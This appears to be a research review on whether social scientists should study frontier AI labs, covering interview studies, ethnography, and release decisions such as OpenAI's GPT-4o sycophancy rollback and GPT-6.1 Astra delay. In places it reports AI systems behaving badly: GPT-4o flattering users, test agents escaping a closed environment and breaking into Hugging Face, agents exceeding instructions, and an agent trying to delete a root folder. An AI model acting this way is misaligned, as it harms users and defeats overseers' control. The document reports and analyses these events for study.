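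Even so, the direction is probably right. When Strauss and colleagues had two AI models sort the papers on testing and evaluation, only about 15% to 35% dealt substantively with what happens after a model's release. Companies and universities did not differ much, which is evidence against commercial incentives as the explanation, since university researchers have no product to protect. A simpler explanation is that university researchers lack data, because companies hold the logs of how people use their models. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies share these logs in tiers: limited samples for academics, more for accredited auditors under confidentiality agreements, and subpoena power for regulators.

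Most of the harms in these sources, such as discrimination and bad financial advice, are far from catastrophic. But people who care mainly about catastrophic risk also have a reason to take this view seriously. Some researchers fear a slow loss of control, in which companies and governments hand one decision after another to AI systems until people can no longer take them back. Each system might pass its tests, and no single release would look like the cause. Evidence of this would have to come from the institutions handing over the decisions.

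Someone who prefers to study laboratories could accept all this and reply that other catastrophes would leave users no time to learn. If a model gives a terrorist group real help with a pathogen, careful monitoring at a hospital will not undo it. For such harms, the important choices are whether to train the model, how to test it and whom to give it to, and the developer makes all of them. A single release decision also affects every customer at once, whereas a study of one hospital mostly helps similar hospitals.

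Labs also use AI themselves. During internal deployment, staff may have a new model write code or help build its successor. A fieldworker who observed them would be studying AI in use, in one of the settings where a mistake could matter most. The two approaches disagree less about method than about which workplace to study.

Finally, Strauss and colleagues blame the research gap partly on an "x-risk" ideology within the companies, meaning a preoccupation with existential risks such as human extinction. They may be right, but counting papers cannot show why researchers chose one topic over another, or which results a company decided not to publish. Finding that out would require interviewing the researchers and preferably observing how they make these choices.

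### Do technical, policy or field-building work instead

Vael Gates once planned to do much the kind of research that this view advises against. In June 2021, Gates had just finished a doctorate in computational cognitive science and hoped to carry out an ethnography of AI researchers, according to a profile by HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2021). On 20 July 2022, after interviewing AI researchers about safety, Gates published *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research* on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Gates (2022) argued that most social scientists who wanted to reduce risks from AI would do better in some other kind of work.

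The post begins with an argument about a well-known paper, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019). Irving and Askell worked at OpenAI and wanted help with a technical problem, not studies of laboratories. One way to give an AI system human values is to ask people a very large number of questions and train the system on their answers. But people have biases, lack expertise and cannot always follow a complicated argument, so developers need to know which ways of asking produce good answers.

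Their main example was a training method called debate. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Irving and Askell hoped that honesty would be the winning strategy, because an honest debater could expose a liar's mistakes. For example, if the question is where to go on holiday, one system might suggest Bali. The other might object that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the first might answer that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of these points but can follow them. But a biased judge might reward whichever system said what the judge wanted to hear. Irving and Askell suspected that debate would work only with judges above some level of ability.

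Language models in 2019 could not debate well enough to test the idea, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the part of the AI systems. Experiments could then show whether some people judge better than others, whether training improves them, and whether skill at judging one subject carries over to another. As an illustration rather than as data, they described an informal debate at OpenAI between two people who knew quantum computing, about how fast a quantum computer could solve a certain kind of logic problem. One of the debaters was lying, and every judge correctly identified which one.

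Irving and Askell said in their announcement of the paper on OpenAI's website that the company was hiring full-time social science researchers. Gates thought that people had read too much into the paper's title, and that the paper described jobs for a few leading cognitive scientists with doctorates who had run large experiments on people and could also program.

Gates fitted that description and noticed that few employers wanted such a person. OpenAI and Ought, a small research organization, had been hiring when the paper came out. By 2022 Gates knew of one opening, at DeepMind, and an applicant said the early interviews covered coding and neural networks instead of experiments on people. Gates tentatively guessed that zero to two such jobs appeared each year.

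Gates may have described the job market fairly, but the description does not match the paper. Irving and Askell wanted economists, political scientists and social psychologists as well as cognitive scientists, and wrote that the experiments would not require a background in machine learning. They thought that training an advanced system might eventually take tens of thousands of human judges and many researchers to work with them. The "few" was Gates's own estimate of demand. But Gates was right that the paper gives little support to someone who wants to do ethnography, because it calls for controlled experiments.

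Gates then discussed "meta-research", meaning research about AI researchers and the safety field, which would include most of the work on laboratories. Gates estimated that between five and twenty excellent people were already doing it. Gates had tried to list open questions for others to take up and found this surprisingly hard. Surveys were useful, but researchers tired of answering them, and the results mattered most when someone had already planned how to use them. If 30 more talented people had become available, Gates would probably have sent them to other work.

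Gates recommended technical safety research first, for people with the right skills. For others, the post recommended operations and support jobs, and government policy, which Gates thought could take on more people than academic research on AI governance. Gates's own favourite was field-building, which means recruiting, teaching and advising people who might work on AI safety. Gates argued that research mostly rewards exceptional people, but that someone of more ordinary ability can do useful field-building, as long as some of the recruits end up working on the problem itself.

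The post was explicitly about the jobs available in 2022, and parts of it have aged badly:

- **Funding.** Gates wrote near the height of a boom. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose charitable fund was paying for AI safety work, collapsed less than four months later.
- **The need for human debaters.** Current language models can argue fluently, so researchers no longer need people to stand in for them. They still need to know how well human judges can tell which side is right, so the need for experiments on people has changed but not gone away.
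- **Programming.** A social scientist can now have a language model write much of the code for an experiment. Employers may still test for the skill, but it should keep fewer people out.
- **Competition.** This part seems to have held up. MATS, a large training programme for AI safety researchers, reports accepting roughly 4% to 7% of applicants, and reviewers put the figure for Anthropic's fellowship at about 1.5%.

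The acceptance rates are hard to interpret because many people apply to several programmes and some are unsuited to the work. If they do show that paid places are scarcer than willing applicants, they weaken the case for the option Gates liked best. Persuading one more person to apply achieves little when most applicants already fail to get in, unless that person is unusually good or the recruiter also helps to create jobs. Gates has stayed with that option and, according to their website, now works at FAR.AI, an AI safety organization, and advises Arkose, a nonprofit they founded to help machine learning researchers move into the field.

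The figure of zero to two jobs a year is too old to rely on, and it covered only one kind of job. Gates admitted in the comments that too few governance specialists had reviewed the post. One reader, who had worked on AI safety projects for the British government, replied that the sociologists on those teams had been extremely useful, and that the hard part was finding the openings because people heard about them through personal contacts. That is one person's experience, but it suggests Gates may have underestimated demand within governments.

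Another critic told Gates that the post "conflates job security with true demand", and Gates called this their favourite criticism. A shortage of jobs shows that nobody is paying for a kind of work, but the work could still be useful. Companies have reasons not to pay for a study that might embarrass them.

People who favour studying laboratories can add that Gates's doubts apply mainly to surveys and collections of opinions. Another survey of the same researchers would probably add little, but that does not tell us how much the first long observational study of release decisions would add. Gates also made an exception for people with a clear and fairly ambitious plan to have an impact. An ethnographer might well qualify if a company had invited them in and agreed to respond to their findings.

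The remaining disagreement is mostly about what researchers would give up by studying labs. A cognitive scientist who could run experiments on human judges would give up more than an anthropologist would. But the anthropologist could also take a job with a regulator, where she would immediately be closer to decisions. Her choice depends on whether regulators are short of staff or short of knowledge about how labs behave.

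### Study laboratories to hold them to account

In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) objected to letting a small technical field define safety. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson is a sociologist who had helped lead science policy at the White House. They noted that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on the newest models. Lazar and Nelson thought the technical agenda was inadequate and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the "current and potential dangers" of advanced AI.

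The word "potential" allows for catastrophe, so someone who wants to study labs to prevent one could agree with nearly all of this. The views of the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres are much harder to reconcile with that aim. Their 2024 paper on the "TESCREAL bundle" treats seven movements as one family of beliefs: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Many of their followers expect technology to transform humanity or carry it into space, and some give great weight to the people who might live in the far future. Gebru and Torres connect these beliefs to the history of eugenics and argue that the beliefs explain why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do.

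Torres, who spent ten years in these circles and worked on AI safety, explained the argument in a podcast, Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024). Torres said that the profit motive explains most of what most companies do, but may be less than half of the explanation for AI companies. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg belonged to these circles before they co-founded DeepMind, and believed that a machine far more intelligent than people would either bring about a utopia or destroy humanity by accident. Google bought DeepMind later, hoping to make money from it. Torres added that the AI safety field came out of the same movement as the companies. If so, safety researchers may share too many of the labs' assumptions to judge the labs well.

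Jasmine Sun makes a similar point without the hostility, and her example of DeepMind's early investor fits this history. It is harder to know how much such beliefs matter now. A company with thousands of employees and many billions of dollars from investors may behave much like any other, whatever its founders thought. Jacob Metcalf of Data & Society, who took part in the same podcast, expects business practices and market needs to limit what AI becomes. A fieldworker could help settle this by noting whether staff cite the company's mission, its customers or a rival's launch date when they argue over a release.

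The sociologist Jenna Burrell, another guest, refused to offer a competing vision of the future. She prefers that engineers build tools for particular jobs, such as diagnosing a disease, because people can understand and control them more easily. She and Metcalf had edited a special issue of the journal *First Monday* that included the paper by Gebru and Torres and a study of the safety field by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues. The editors said several of the papers had struggled to get published elsewhere because reviewers disliked explicit talk about power. Authors often blame reviewers for a rejection, so the editors' account is weak evidence of bias, but it helps explain why these critics want to work outside computer science.

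Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) had some of the same suspicions when they reviewed academic writing on existential risk. In September 2024 they searched two large journal databases, Scopus and Web of Science, and found 233 items. After they removed duplicates and papers that were not mainly about the subject, 81 remained. At least two of the three reviewers read each one, looking for assumptions that its authors had not defended.

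Bareis and colleagues found that the papers they reviewed often defined AI by comparing it with a human competitor, or moved from discussing AI to discussing AGI without explaining how one would lead to the other. Some assumed that more computing power would eventually produce consciousness. Others gave numbers for events that nobody knows how to predict. One author concluded that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, while two others suggested that a particular kind of AI system could reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05%. Hardly any of the papers considered the chips, money, laws and companies that any such future would depend on. Bareis and colleagues conclude that fears of runaway AI are closer to "wishful worries", a term for problems it would be nice to have, than to something policymakers should prioritize.

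Bareis and colleagues' criticism of false precision is convincing, but their conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a weak argument can still have a true conclusion. They themselves say that nobody can prove or disprove these futures. Their search terms, such as "existential risk" and "human extinction", would have picked up philosophical essays but could easily have missed an experiment in which a model deceived its testers. Much of the safety field's work also appears outside the two databases they searched, a limitation they partly acknowledge. AI systems have also become far more capable since 2024, which counts against the few papers in the review that expected progress to run into physical limits.

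The review also lumps together people who disagree. It names the investor Marc Andreessen among those who helped bring existential risk into American policymaking, although he is known for ridiculing such fears. A researcher who treated everyone in Silicon Valley as one movement could miss the arguments that determine whether a company delays a model.

Bareis and colleagues strengthen the case for studying labs in one respect. If forecasts of catastrophe leave out the organizations that build AI, someone needs to describe those organizations. Critics of the labs and people who fear a catastrophe would therefore study many of the same things, including who can stop a launch, which test results reach the executives and whose interests count.

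A researcher who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe and a critic of the industry would study the same company for different reasons. Suppose both sit through a launch meeting. The first notices that the team had three days to repeat a test of whether the model helps with biological weapons, after ambiguous results. The critic notices that the team discussed weapons for an hour and never mentioned the poorly paid workers who labelled the training data, or customers who might get bad medical advice. The first researcher might take her notes to the company's safety team, hoping for a longer test. The critic would probably publish hers, so that courts, journalists and the people affected could use them. She might also treat the safety team as something to study.

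The critics object that adopting the aim of reducing catastrophic risk would let the companies and their allies decide which harms deserve attention, and might make the companies look more responsible than they are. When people demand a rival vision from Burrell, she answers that she does not accept the terms of that debate, and the same answer applies here.

The best reply borrows from the critics. Latour and Woolgar did not assume that the scientists they watched were right, and an observer who accepts a lab's list of dangers cannot notice what is missing from it. Vaughan went looking for misconduct at NASA and changed her mind when she read the rules, so a critical purpose need not determine what a researcher finds. Some remedies would also serve both aims. For example, a rule protecting employees who speak out would cover warnings about a bioweapon as well as warnings about biased medical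 advice.

But the critics' position has a drawback if catastrophic risk is real. An observer who is sure that talk of losing control is marketing may dismiss a serious warning as more of the same, while one who shares the lab's fears may treat an ordinary sales decision as a matter of human survival. A team with one of each would be uncomfortable to run, but they would at least have to defend their interpretations of the same events to each other.

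### The factual questions behind the disagreement

The dispute is partly about values, especially how much weight to give present harms. The rest depends on questions that evidence could at least partly answer.

| Factual question | "Yes" would favour | "No" would favour |
|---|---|---|
| Do developers' choices affect catastrophic risk more than the conditions in which people use AI? | Studying labs, for either purpose | Studying AI in use |
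| Can fieldwork or interviews reveal things about labs that tests and published documents miss? | Studying labs, for either purpose | Technical, policy or field-building work |
| Do deadlines, habits and lines of authority change which models a lab releases? | Studying labs, for either purpose | Technical work on better tests and safeguards |
| Do shared beliefs distort the AI safety field's judgement of what is dangerous? | Holding labs to account without adopting the field's account of risk | Studying labs with that account as a starting point |
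| Can outsiders get close enough to observe decisions and remain free to publish? | Fieldwork inside labs | Studying AI in use, or criticizing labs from public records and former employees' accounts |
| Would companies or regulators act on the findings in time? | Studying labs to reduce catastrophic risk | Technical, policy or field-building work |

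## What interviews and fieldwork with AI developers have found

Research on the people who build AI is scarce, so there is little evidence on whether it reveals anything that tests and published documents miss. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorted 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025 by the evidence they used. About 1% studied people, while almost 94% relied on automated measurements. All the papers came from computing and AI ethics venues, which excludes ethnographies in anthropology journals, though few of those exist.

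Most of the available studies rely on interviews, which record what people believe, expect or remember. An AI researcher who tells an interviewer that her company will keep its best model private is forecasting a decision in which she may have no say. To learn what a company does when it has to choose, social scientists must observe the decision or obtain records of it.

### Researchers on the automation of their own work

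Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviews were about AI systems that could do the work of AI researchers. Such systems might design better successors, which might design better ones still. Two earlier interview studies on the same subject, with eight and five participants, focused mainly on bottlenecks and forecasts. Field and colleagues also asked about risks, company decisions and regulation.

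They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them by video for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the 25 worked at a frontier lab and four had left one. Nine were academics, including five doctoral students. The other five were two researchers at large technology companies, a startup founder and two people at nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen expected it to amplify other dangers, since faster progress would bring them all closer, and 17 feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could improve themselves, but 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth, most often because computing power might run short. The paper's abstract lists concentration of power among the concerns participants raised most often, but by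 the paper's own count it came up in only six transcripts.

The figure of 20 out of 25 is a poor estimate of what AI researchers in general think because of how the participants were recruited. Field and colleagues found seven by searching the literature for terms such as "intelligence explosion", and eight through conference workshops on related topics. The other ten came through recommendations and professional contacts, some of them from MATS, the training programme for AI safety researchers, which also funded the study. People who have published on self-improving AI probably take it more seriously than other AI researchers do. The team looked for critics and asked participants to suggest people who disagreed with them, but nobody knows what the 157 people who were not interviewed would have said.

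The questions may also have influenced the answers. Before asking what companies would do with such systems, the interviewer asked about *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a year, and summarized it for anyone who had not read it.

### Why a lab might keep its best model to itself

Participants then considered whether a company would release a model that greatly speeds up AI research or keep it for internal use, and the reasons they gave are the most useful part of the study.

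| Expected outcome | Reason | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | A release would help competitors | 12 |
| Internal use | Computing power is scarce, and the lab's own research is a better use of it | 10 |
| Internal use | Others could copy the model's abilities or misuse them | 6 |
| Public release | The company needs revenue and investors | 10 |
| Public release | Governments would step in | 7 |
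| Public release | The company's business model or culture favours openness | 6 |
| Public release | Customers know of valuable uses that the lab does not | 4 |
| Public release | The lab could not keep its advantage secret for long | 3 |

These are not votes, because one person could give reasons on both sides.

On computing power, a former frontier lab researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries. A lab that believed this would lose money by renting its chips to customers instead of using them for research. The startup founder thought that researchers exaggerate the chance of secrecy because they spend their time thinking about superintelligence, while their employers have to raise perhaps $20 billion a year and show investors growing revenue. A doctoral student expected a compromise, with a lab training a very large model that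 it never sells and using it to teach the cheaper models that it does sell.

Field and colleagues give two figures for how many of their 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced systems for internal use. The figure is 17 in the abstract but ten in the chart, which covers only the 20 people who gave a clear answer. The chart lists the other ten under public release (four) and "nuanced" (six). Field and colleagues do not explain the difference.

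The difference between the two figures may be partly a matter of wording. The doctoral student's compromise would count towards the abstract's looser statement, but would fit the chart's "nuanced" group. Even if all six people in that group expected something similar, the total would be 16, so at least one of the 17 must have come from outside these two groups. The figures may also differ because the first author identified themes by reading the transcripts, whereas Claude, Anthropic's language model, sorted participants into the categories for the charts. Ten out of 20 is the safer figure for people who plainly forecast internal use, since 17 out of 25 probably includes people who expected a mixture.

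For the charts, Claude read one anonymized transcript at a time, pulled out the relevant quotations and chose a category or recorded no clear position. The first author developed the themes alone, and the team did not calculate how often a second reader would have agreed. The lack of a second human reader matters most when moving two or three people to another category would change a headline figure. Some readers may also object that Claude's developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies whose behaviour the participants were predicting, but this seems a smaller problem.

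Concern about internal deployment predates the interviews. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) cites a primer on the subject, *AI Behind Closed Doors*, that appeared in April 2025, four months before the interviews began. The interviews add the commercial reasoning, which suggests that outsiders could watch how a lab divides its computing power between customers and its own research.

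Companies have since published more about this themselves. By November 2026, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) could cite the Anthropic Institute's measurements of the pace of AI development inside labs and an OpenAI report on how the company monitors its internal coding agents for misalignment. These sources are probably more informative about internal use than 25 forecasts from 2025, although the companies decide what to include.

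Interviewees also disagreed about "red lines", meaning limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. Safety frameworks depend on fixed thresholds like these, but a forecasting researcher argued that the more precisely someone defines a limit, for instance as a score on a particular test, the less it tracks the danger that prompted it. Five participants clearly preferred transparency rules, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research.

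### Why labs and universities disagree

Researchers currently at frontier labs mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected large obstacles that would require new ideas. But one professor saw nothing to stop AI from doing a doctoral student's work, and one lab researcher expected gradual change that everyone would be able to see.

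Participants offered several explanations for the gap. The researcher who had compared computing costs with salaries said that people inside labs remember seeing earlier objections to AI progress fail. One academic said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a professor described scepticism as part of academic culture. A lab researcher thought that academics also feared losing funding.

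None of this shows who is right. Participants pointed out that firm believers tend to leave universities for the labs, so lab researchers may have been convinced before they joined. Sceptics added that labs have an incentive to impress investors. The comparison covers only seven current lab researchers and nine academics, so interviewing a few different people could have changed the result.

Still, the interviews describe what staff discuss at work, which a safety framework would not. Staff at the labs said that they regularly discussed runaway self-improvement and that their leaders encouraged these discussions. One said that the leaders raised these worries themselves. This makes it less likely that lab staff are unaware of the danger. However, people can discuss a danger openly for years and still approve each new step towards it, as NASA's engineers did with the O-rings. None of the quoted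 remarks describes such a discussion delaying a model.

### What lab researchers say off the record

Jasmine Sun, a journalist, has interviewed researchers at frontier labs about their motives. She told 80,000 Hours that she spoke with each for about an hour, off the record, and asked how they saw the future. Some were friends and others were strangers. She said that almost all of them, whatever their politics, had no idea what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades.

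According to Sun, it is not unusual for lab researchers to think that AI has about a 10% chance of killing everyone. She asked why they kept building it. Many believed that the benefits, such as an end to disease, justified the risk. Others thought that somebody would build it anyway, so a careful person might as well be involved and own a share of the result. She also met a few influential people who did not much mind whether humans stayed in control, though she does not think this view is common at the labs.

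Sun's promise of confidentiality probably made people more candid, but it also means nobody can check what they said. She does not say how many lab researchers she interviewed. In *notes on AI, labor, and China*, on jasmi.news, she counts more than 50 interviews for a *New York Times* essay on AI and work, but that total includes economists and policy experts. She describes talk of a "permanent underclass" as partly a joke, but takes it seriously because she has seen it affect where people work. A friend studying AI at Berkeley told her that about half of the friend's doctoral cohort had left early for jobs at AI labs.

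The belief that someone else will build it anyway could matter for catastrophic risk, because a researcher who holds it may think a delay would only help a competitor and so be slower to ask for one. This is a guess, since Sun's sources were explaining why they had taken their jobs, not how they had acted in them. Sun also suspects that some executives express concern about safety to recruit researchers who care about it. If she is right, it may be less reassuring that leaders discuss safety with their staff than the lab researchers in Field and colleagues' study assumed.

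Former employees' memoirs can also be skewed towards events that are memorable and not confidential. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) describes his junior job at the company between October 2022 and May 2023. He took few notes, reconstructs the conversations from memory, and warns that his experience does not show what Anthropic is like in general. He recalls a co-founder telling him that serious people in Washington were following AI closely and trusted the co-founder, which persuaded Vendrov to take the job. He says he favours emotional moments like this because they are easier to remember and he can describe them without going against the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. Other former employees have probably signed similar agreements, so their memoirs are likely to be least informative about test results and launch decisions.

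### Responsibility without authority

People can describe their own recent work more reliably than they can predict what a company will do. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM who were building AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks by operating other software. IBM is not a frontier lab in the sense used here, and these teams were building products on existing models, but they had to decide which risks to deal with before customers used the product.

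The developers first filled in a questionnaire about which risks applied to their product. Each developer then ranked five of those risks, which Lee and colleagues had picked at random, and explained the order. Next, each developer chose a risk their team had tried to reduce and drew a diagram of its causes, its consequences and the controls for each. This made it harder for them to give a general answer about taking safety seriously.

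The developers mostly ranked risks by their effect on the product. Fourteen prioritized risks that would make the agent worse at its task, 13 risks that would put users off, 12 failures after launch and 11 breaches of regulation. They paid less attention to wider harms, such as job losses. Some gave a risk higher priority because nobody fully understood how to prevent it.

Twenty-two developers said that safeguards added engineering work, and nine mentioned time pressure. Twelve said that safety conflicted with performance, because limiting what an agent could do, the usual way to make it safer, also made it less useful. Security staff had flagged one team's agent for trying to find and delete the root folder, which holds everything else on a computer.

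Fifteen of the 35 interviewees said that some risks belonged to another team or fell outside their job. One developer's agent depended on another team's tool, which had a security flaw. That team did not consider the flaw a priority, so the developer's team had to work around it. Another developer said, "I'm the tech guy", and left regulatory questions to the organization. Each position is reasonable on its own, but together they can leave nobody responsible for a known risk.

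Neither a published list of risks nor a test of the finished agent would show this. A test might find the security flaw, but not why it was still there. The study relies on developers' own accounts, and everyone in it had already worked on reducing risks, so it leaves out less interested colleagues. The three people who coded the interviews were IBM employees, although researchers from outside the company helped develop the categories.

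Researchers had found a similar problem among corporate ethics staff several years earlier. In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd studied "ethics owners", the employees responsible for handling ethical problems at Silicon Valley companies. These employees had to turn outside criticism into procedures that suited companies with great faith in technology and markets. In *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova and colleagues (2021) interviewed practitioners trying to make AI development more responsible. The practitioners described unclear accountability, incentives that conflicted with their work, and managers who mostly reacted to outside pressure.

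*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest account of how this happens. A company asks an employee to make its products ethical, but other people control the launch date, the budget and the engineers' targets. The company rewards those people for shipping products and meeting numerical goals, and ethical improvements are hard to measure. The ethics worker has to persuade one team at a time, and may have to start again when a reorganization breaks up the team. Ethics workers who keep objecting take a personal risk, and the product manager can launch anyway.

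Some researchers doubt that a lack of authority is the main problem. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people involved with AI systems for fighting human trafficking. The interviewees were strongly committed to the cause but disagreed about what responsible work required. Do-Ngoc and Carmel think this is because people's professions and institutions shape which choices they see as ethical questions. For example, developers may think that deciding which features of an online advertisement suggest trafficking is a technical matter. But those features also appear in advertisements for consensual sex work, so a poor choice could put the wrong people under surveillance.

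The two explanations suggest different remedies. If safety staff lack authority, a company could give them a veto over launches. But a veto would achieve little if nobody recognizes that a decision affects safety, for instance when a team chooses how many attempts a model gets at a dangerous task.

Safety teams at today's frontier labs differ from the ethics staff in these studies. They have written thresholds, a formal place in the release process and employers who say that catastrophe is possible. But they may still lack the formal authority to make decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a rule under which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only advises, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision. On paper, the group's position resembles that of the ethics staff, but the rule does not show how often the leadership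 has gone against the group's advice.

### What observers have seen so far

In the university chatbot study described in the first section, the observer kept daily notes with headings for decision points, the reasons people gave and the trade-offs they accepted. Szymanski and colleagues report that she saw the team set thresholds, revise or drop criteria, and choose between an expert's judgement and a language model's score.

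The teaching experts grew tired of repetitive tasks and found it hard to write evaluation criteria because they knew little about AI. Some also worried about their knowledge becoming training data. Tests for dangerous biological knowledge also depend on specialists, and readers might not be able to tell from a published score whether those specialists were tired or unsure what to look for. An observer at a frontier lab could check for these problems. She would also have to consider her own influence on the work, since the chatbot team reflected more on its choices when it knew a researcher was present.

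Spencer Kaplan, an anthropologist at Yale, spent time in an unnamed startup that makes AI agents and in an unnamed AI safety lab, according to the Social Media Collective's *Introducing our 2026 Interns!* (2026). The Wenner-Gren Foundation's grant record, *Spencer Marc Kaplan*, describes his plan to combine observation, interviews and media analysis, and to follow AI researchers both at work and outside it. He is interested in people who build AI systems yet describe them as beyond comprehension and control. His dissertation is about how these developers study and deploy the systems with methods borrowed from the human sciences and from the management of workers, according to a profile by New York University's Institute for Public Knowledge, *Spencer Kaplan*.

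That could produce evidence about how developers decide that they understand a model well enough to use it, but most of it has not been published yet. According to the Foresight Institute's profile of Kaplan, he is still writing the ethnography, and the only article it lists from his work on AI is about Burning Man, an annual festival in the Nevada desert. The article, *Technics in the Dust*, on the blog of the anthropology group CASTAC, describes his trip to the 2024 festival, which AI developers had urged him to attend. Participants build a temporary city in harsh conditions, with their own water systems and shelters, and Kaplan compares this to a rehearsal for founding a civilization. He heard similar ambitions from AI developers in San Francisco.

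Kaplan reports that the developers take these ambitions seriously and debate detailed scenarios of the future they think they are building. His observation counts against the view that such talk is only marketing, and it agrees with what Sun heard, but it is not evidence about how anyone tests a model. He started fieldwork around 2024, and his main findings are still unpublished in late 2026, which is normal for an anthropology dissertation but slow compared with the release of new models.

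The most informative recent study of work inside a frontier lab is Anthropic's own, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). It reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company worked six times as many hours as employees did. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents and make the agents' work easier to see.

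Wilmers and colleagues were studying jobs, but this finding also concerns safety. If employees cannot read most of what their agents produce, they have fewer chances to notice an agent doing something it should not. Safety then depends more on monitoring tools and on how people respond to their alerts. The study shows that social research inside a lab can reveal a possible weakness in oversight that testing the model alone would miss. But Anthropic published this research about itself, and the research does not cover how the company decides to release a model.

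Searches of research papers and news coverage turned up no published study in which a researcher watched a frontier lab make a release decision. Even sociologists who study AI safety often work from material they can collect without a company's permission. For example, *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for a sociology conference in August 2026, draws on published experiments, collaboration networks and job advertisements.

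Published rules show who makes the final decisions at a company such as OpenAI, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that OpenAI could be clearer about when it makes these decisions and whether it revisits them. Outsiders know what people argued about before a particular launch, and what changed their minds, only from journalists, court records, former employees and the companies' own statements.

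## Whether organizational factors decide which models are released

OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly explained some of their recent release decisions, and journalists have added details from employees. In April 2025, OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o although some of the company's testers had doubts. In September 2026, the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned launch. Anthropic offers its Claude Mythos models only to organizations it has approved.

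Organizational factors include deadlines, habits, lines of authority and rules about what counts as evidence. They decided a release if a differently run company, with the same model and the same competitors, would have made a different choice. Nobody can rerun a launch to test this, so the next best thing is to establish who could object and what settled the decision, and then ask whether a simpler explanation would account for it.

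### GPT-4o: testers' doubts against good numbers

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

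OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the review before the launch in unusual detail. Automated tests measured mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, which the company called "vibe checks". Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly checked whether the model might help a malicious user. Once a model seemed good enough, OpenAI tested it with a small number of users and recorded their ratings, preferences and patterns of use.

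The update did well on the automated tests, and the users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI launched the update despite what it called "the subjective flags of the expert testers", citing the favourable response from users. A week later, it described this as the wrong call.

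Testers could object, but their objections had little influence unless they had numbers to support them. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was to let automated tests and user trials overrule the testers. The people with doubts had to prove their case, as Thiokol's engineers had to on the night before the Challenger launch.

The user trials also shared a weakness with the training, because OpenAI relied partly on the same kind of user rating to train the model and to judge the result. It had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, and one of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer agreement, so this reward probably made the model more agreeable.

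OpenAI's launch process did not include a test for sycophancy. But the company's written principles for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers there were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The company had not yet made that research part of its launch review, so a differently run company might have caught the problem with the same technology.

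This was far from a catastrophe. OpenAI had separate checks for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it could withdraw the update within days. The account is also the company's own, and it is less embarrassing for a company to say it trusted the wrong numbers than to say it put growth first.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a launch that OpenAI cancelled

GPT-6.1 Astra came after a summer of security incidents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI learned of the break-in a week later, according to Fortune (2026).

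The dates below come from OpenAI's account of Astra's development and two 2026 news reports, Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* and Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Paused some training of its most capable models for two weeks while it secured its systems |
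| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, and paused internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had held back for longer |
| 3 September | Began releasing GPT-6 Astra |
| Week before 28 September | Paused training of its most advanced models again, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions |
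| 28 September | Confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra |

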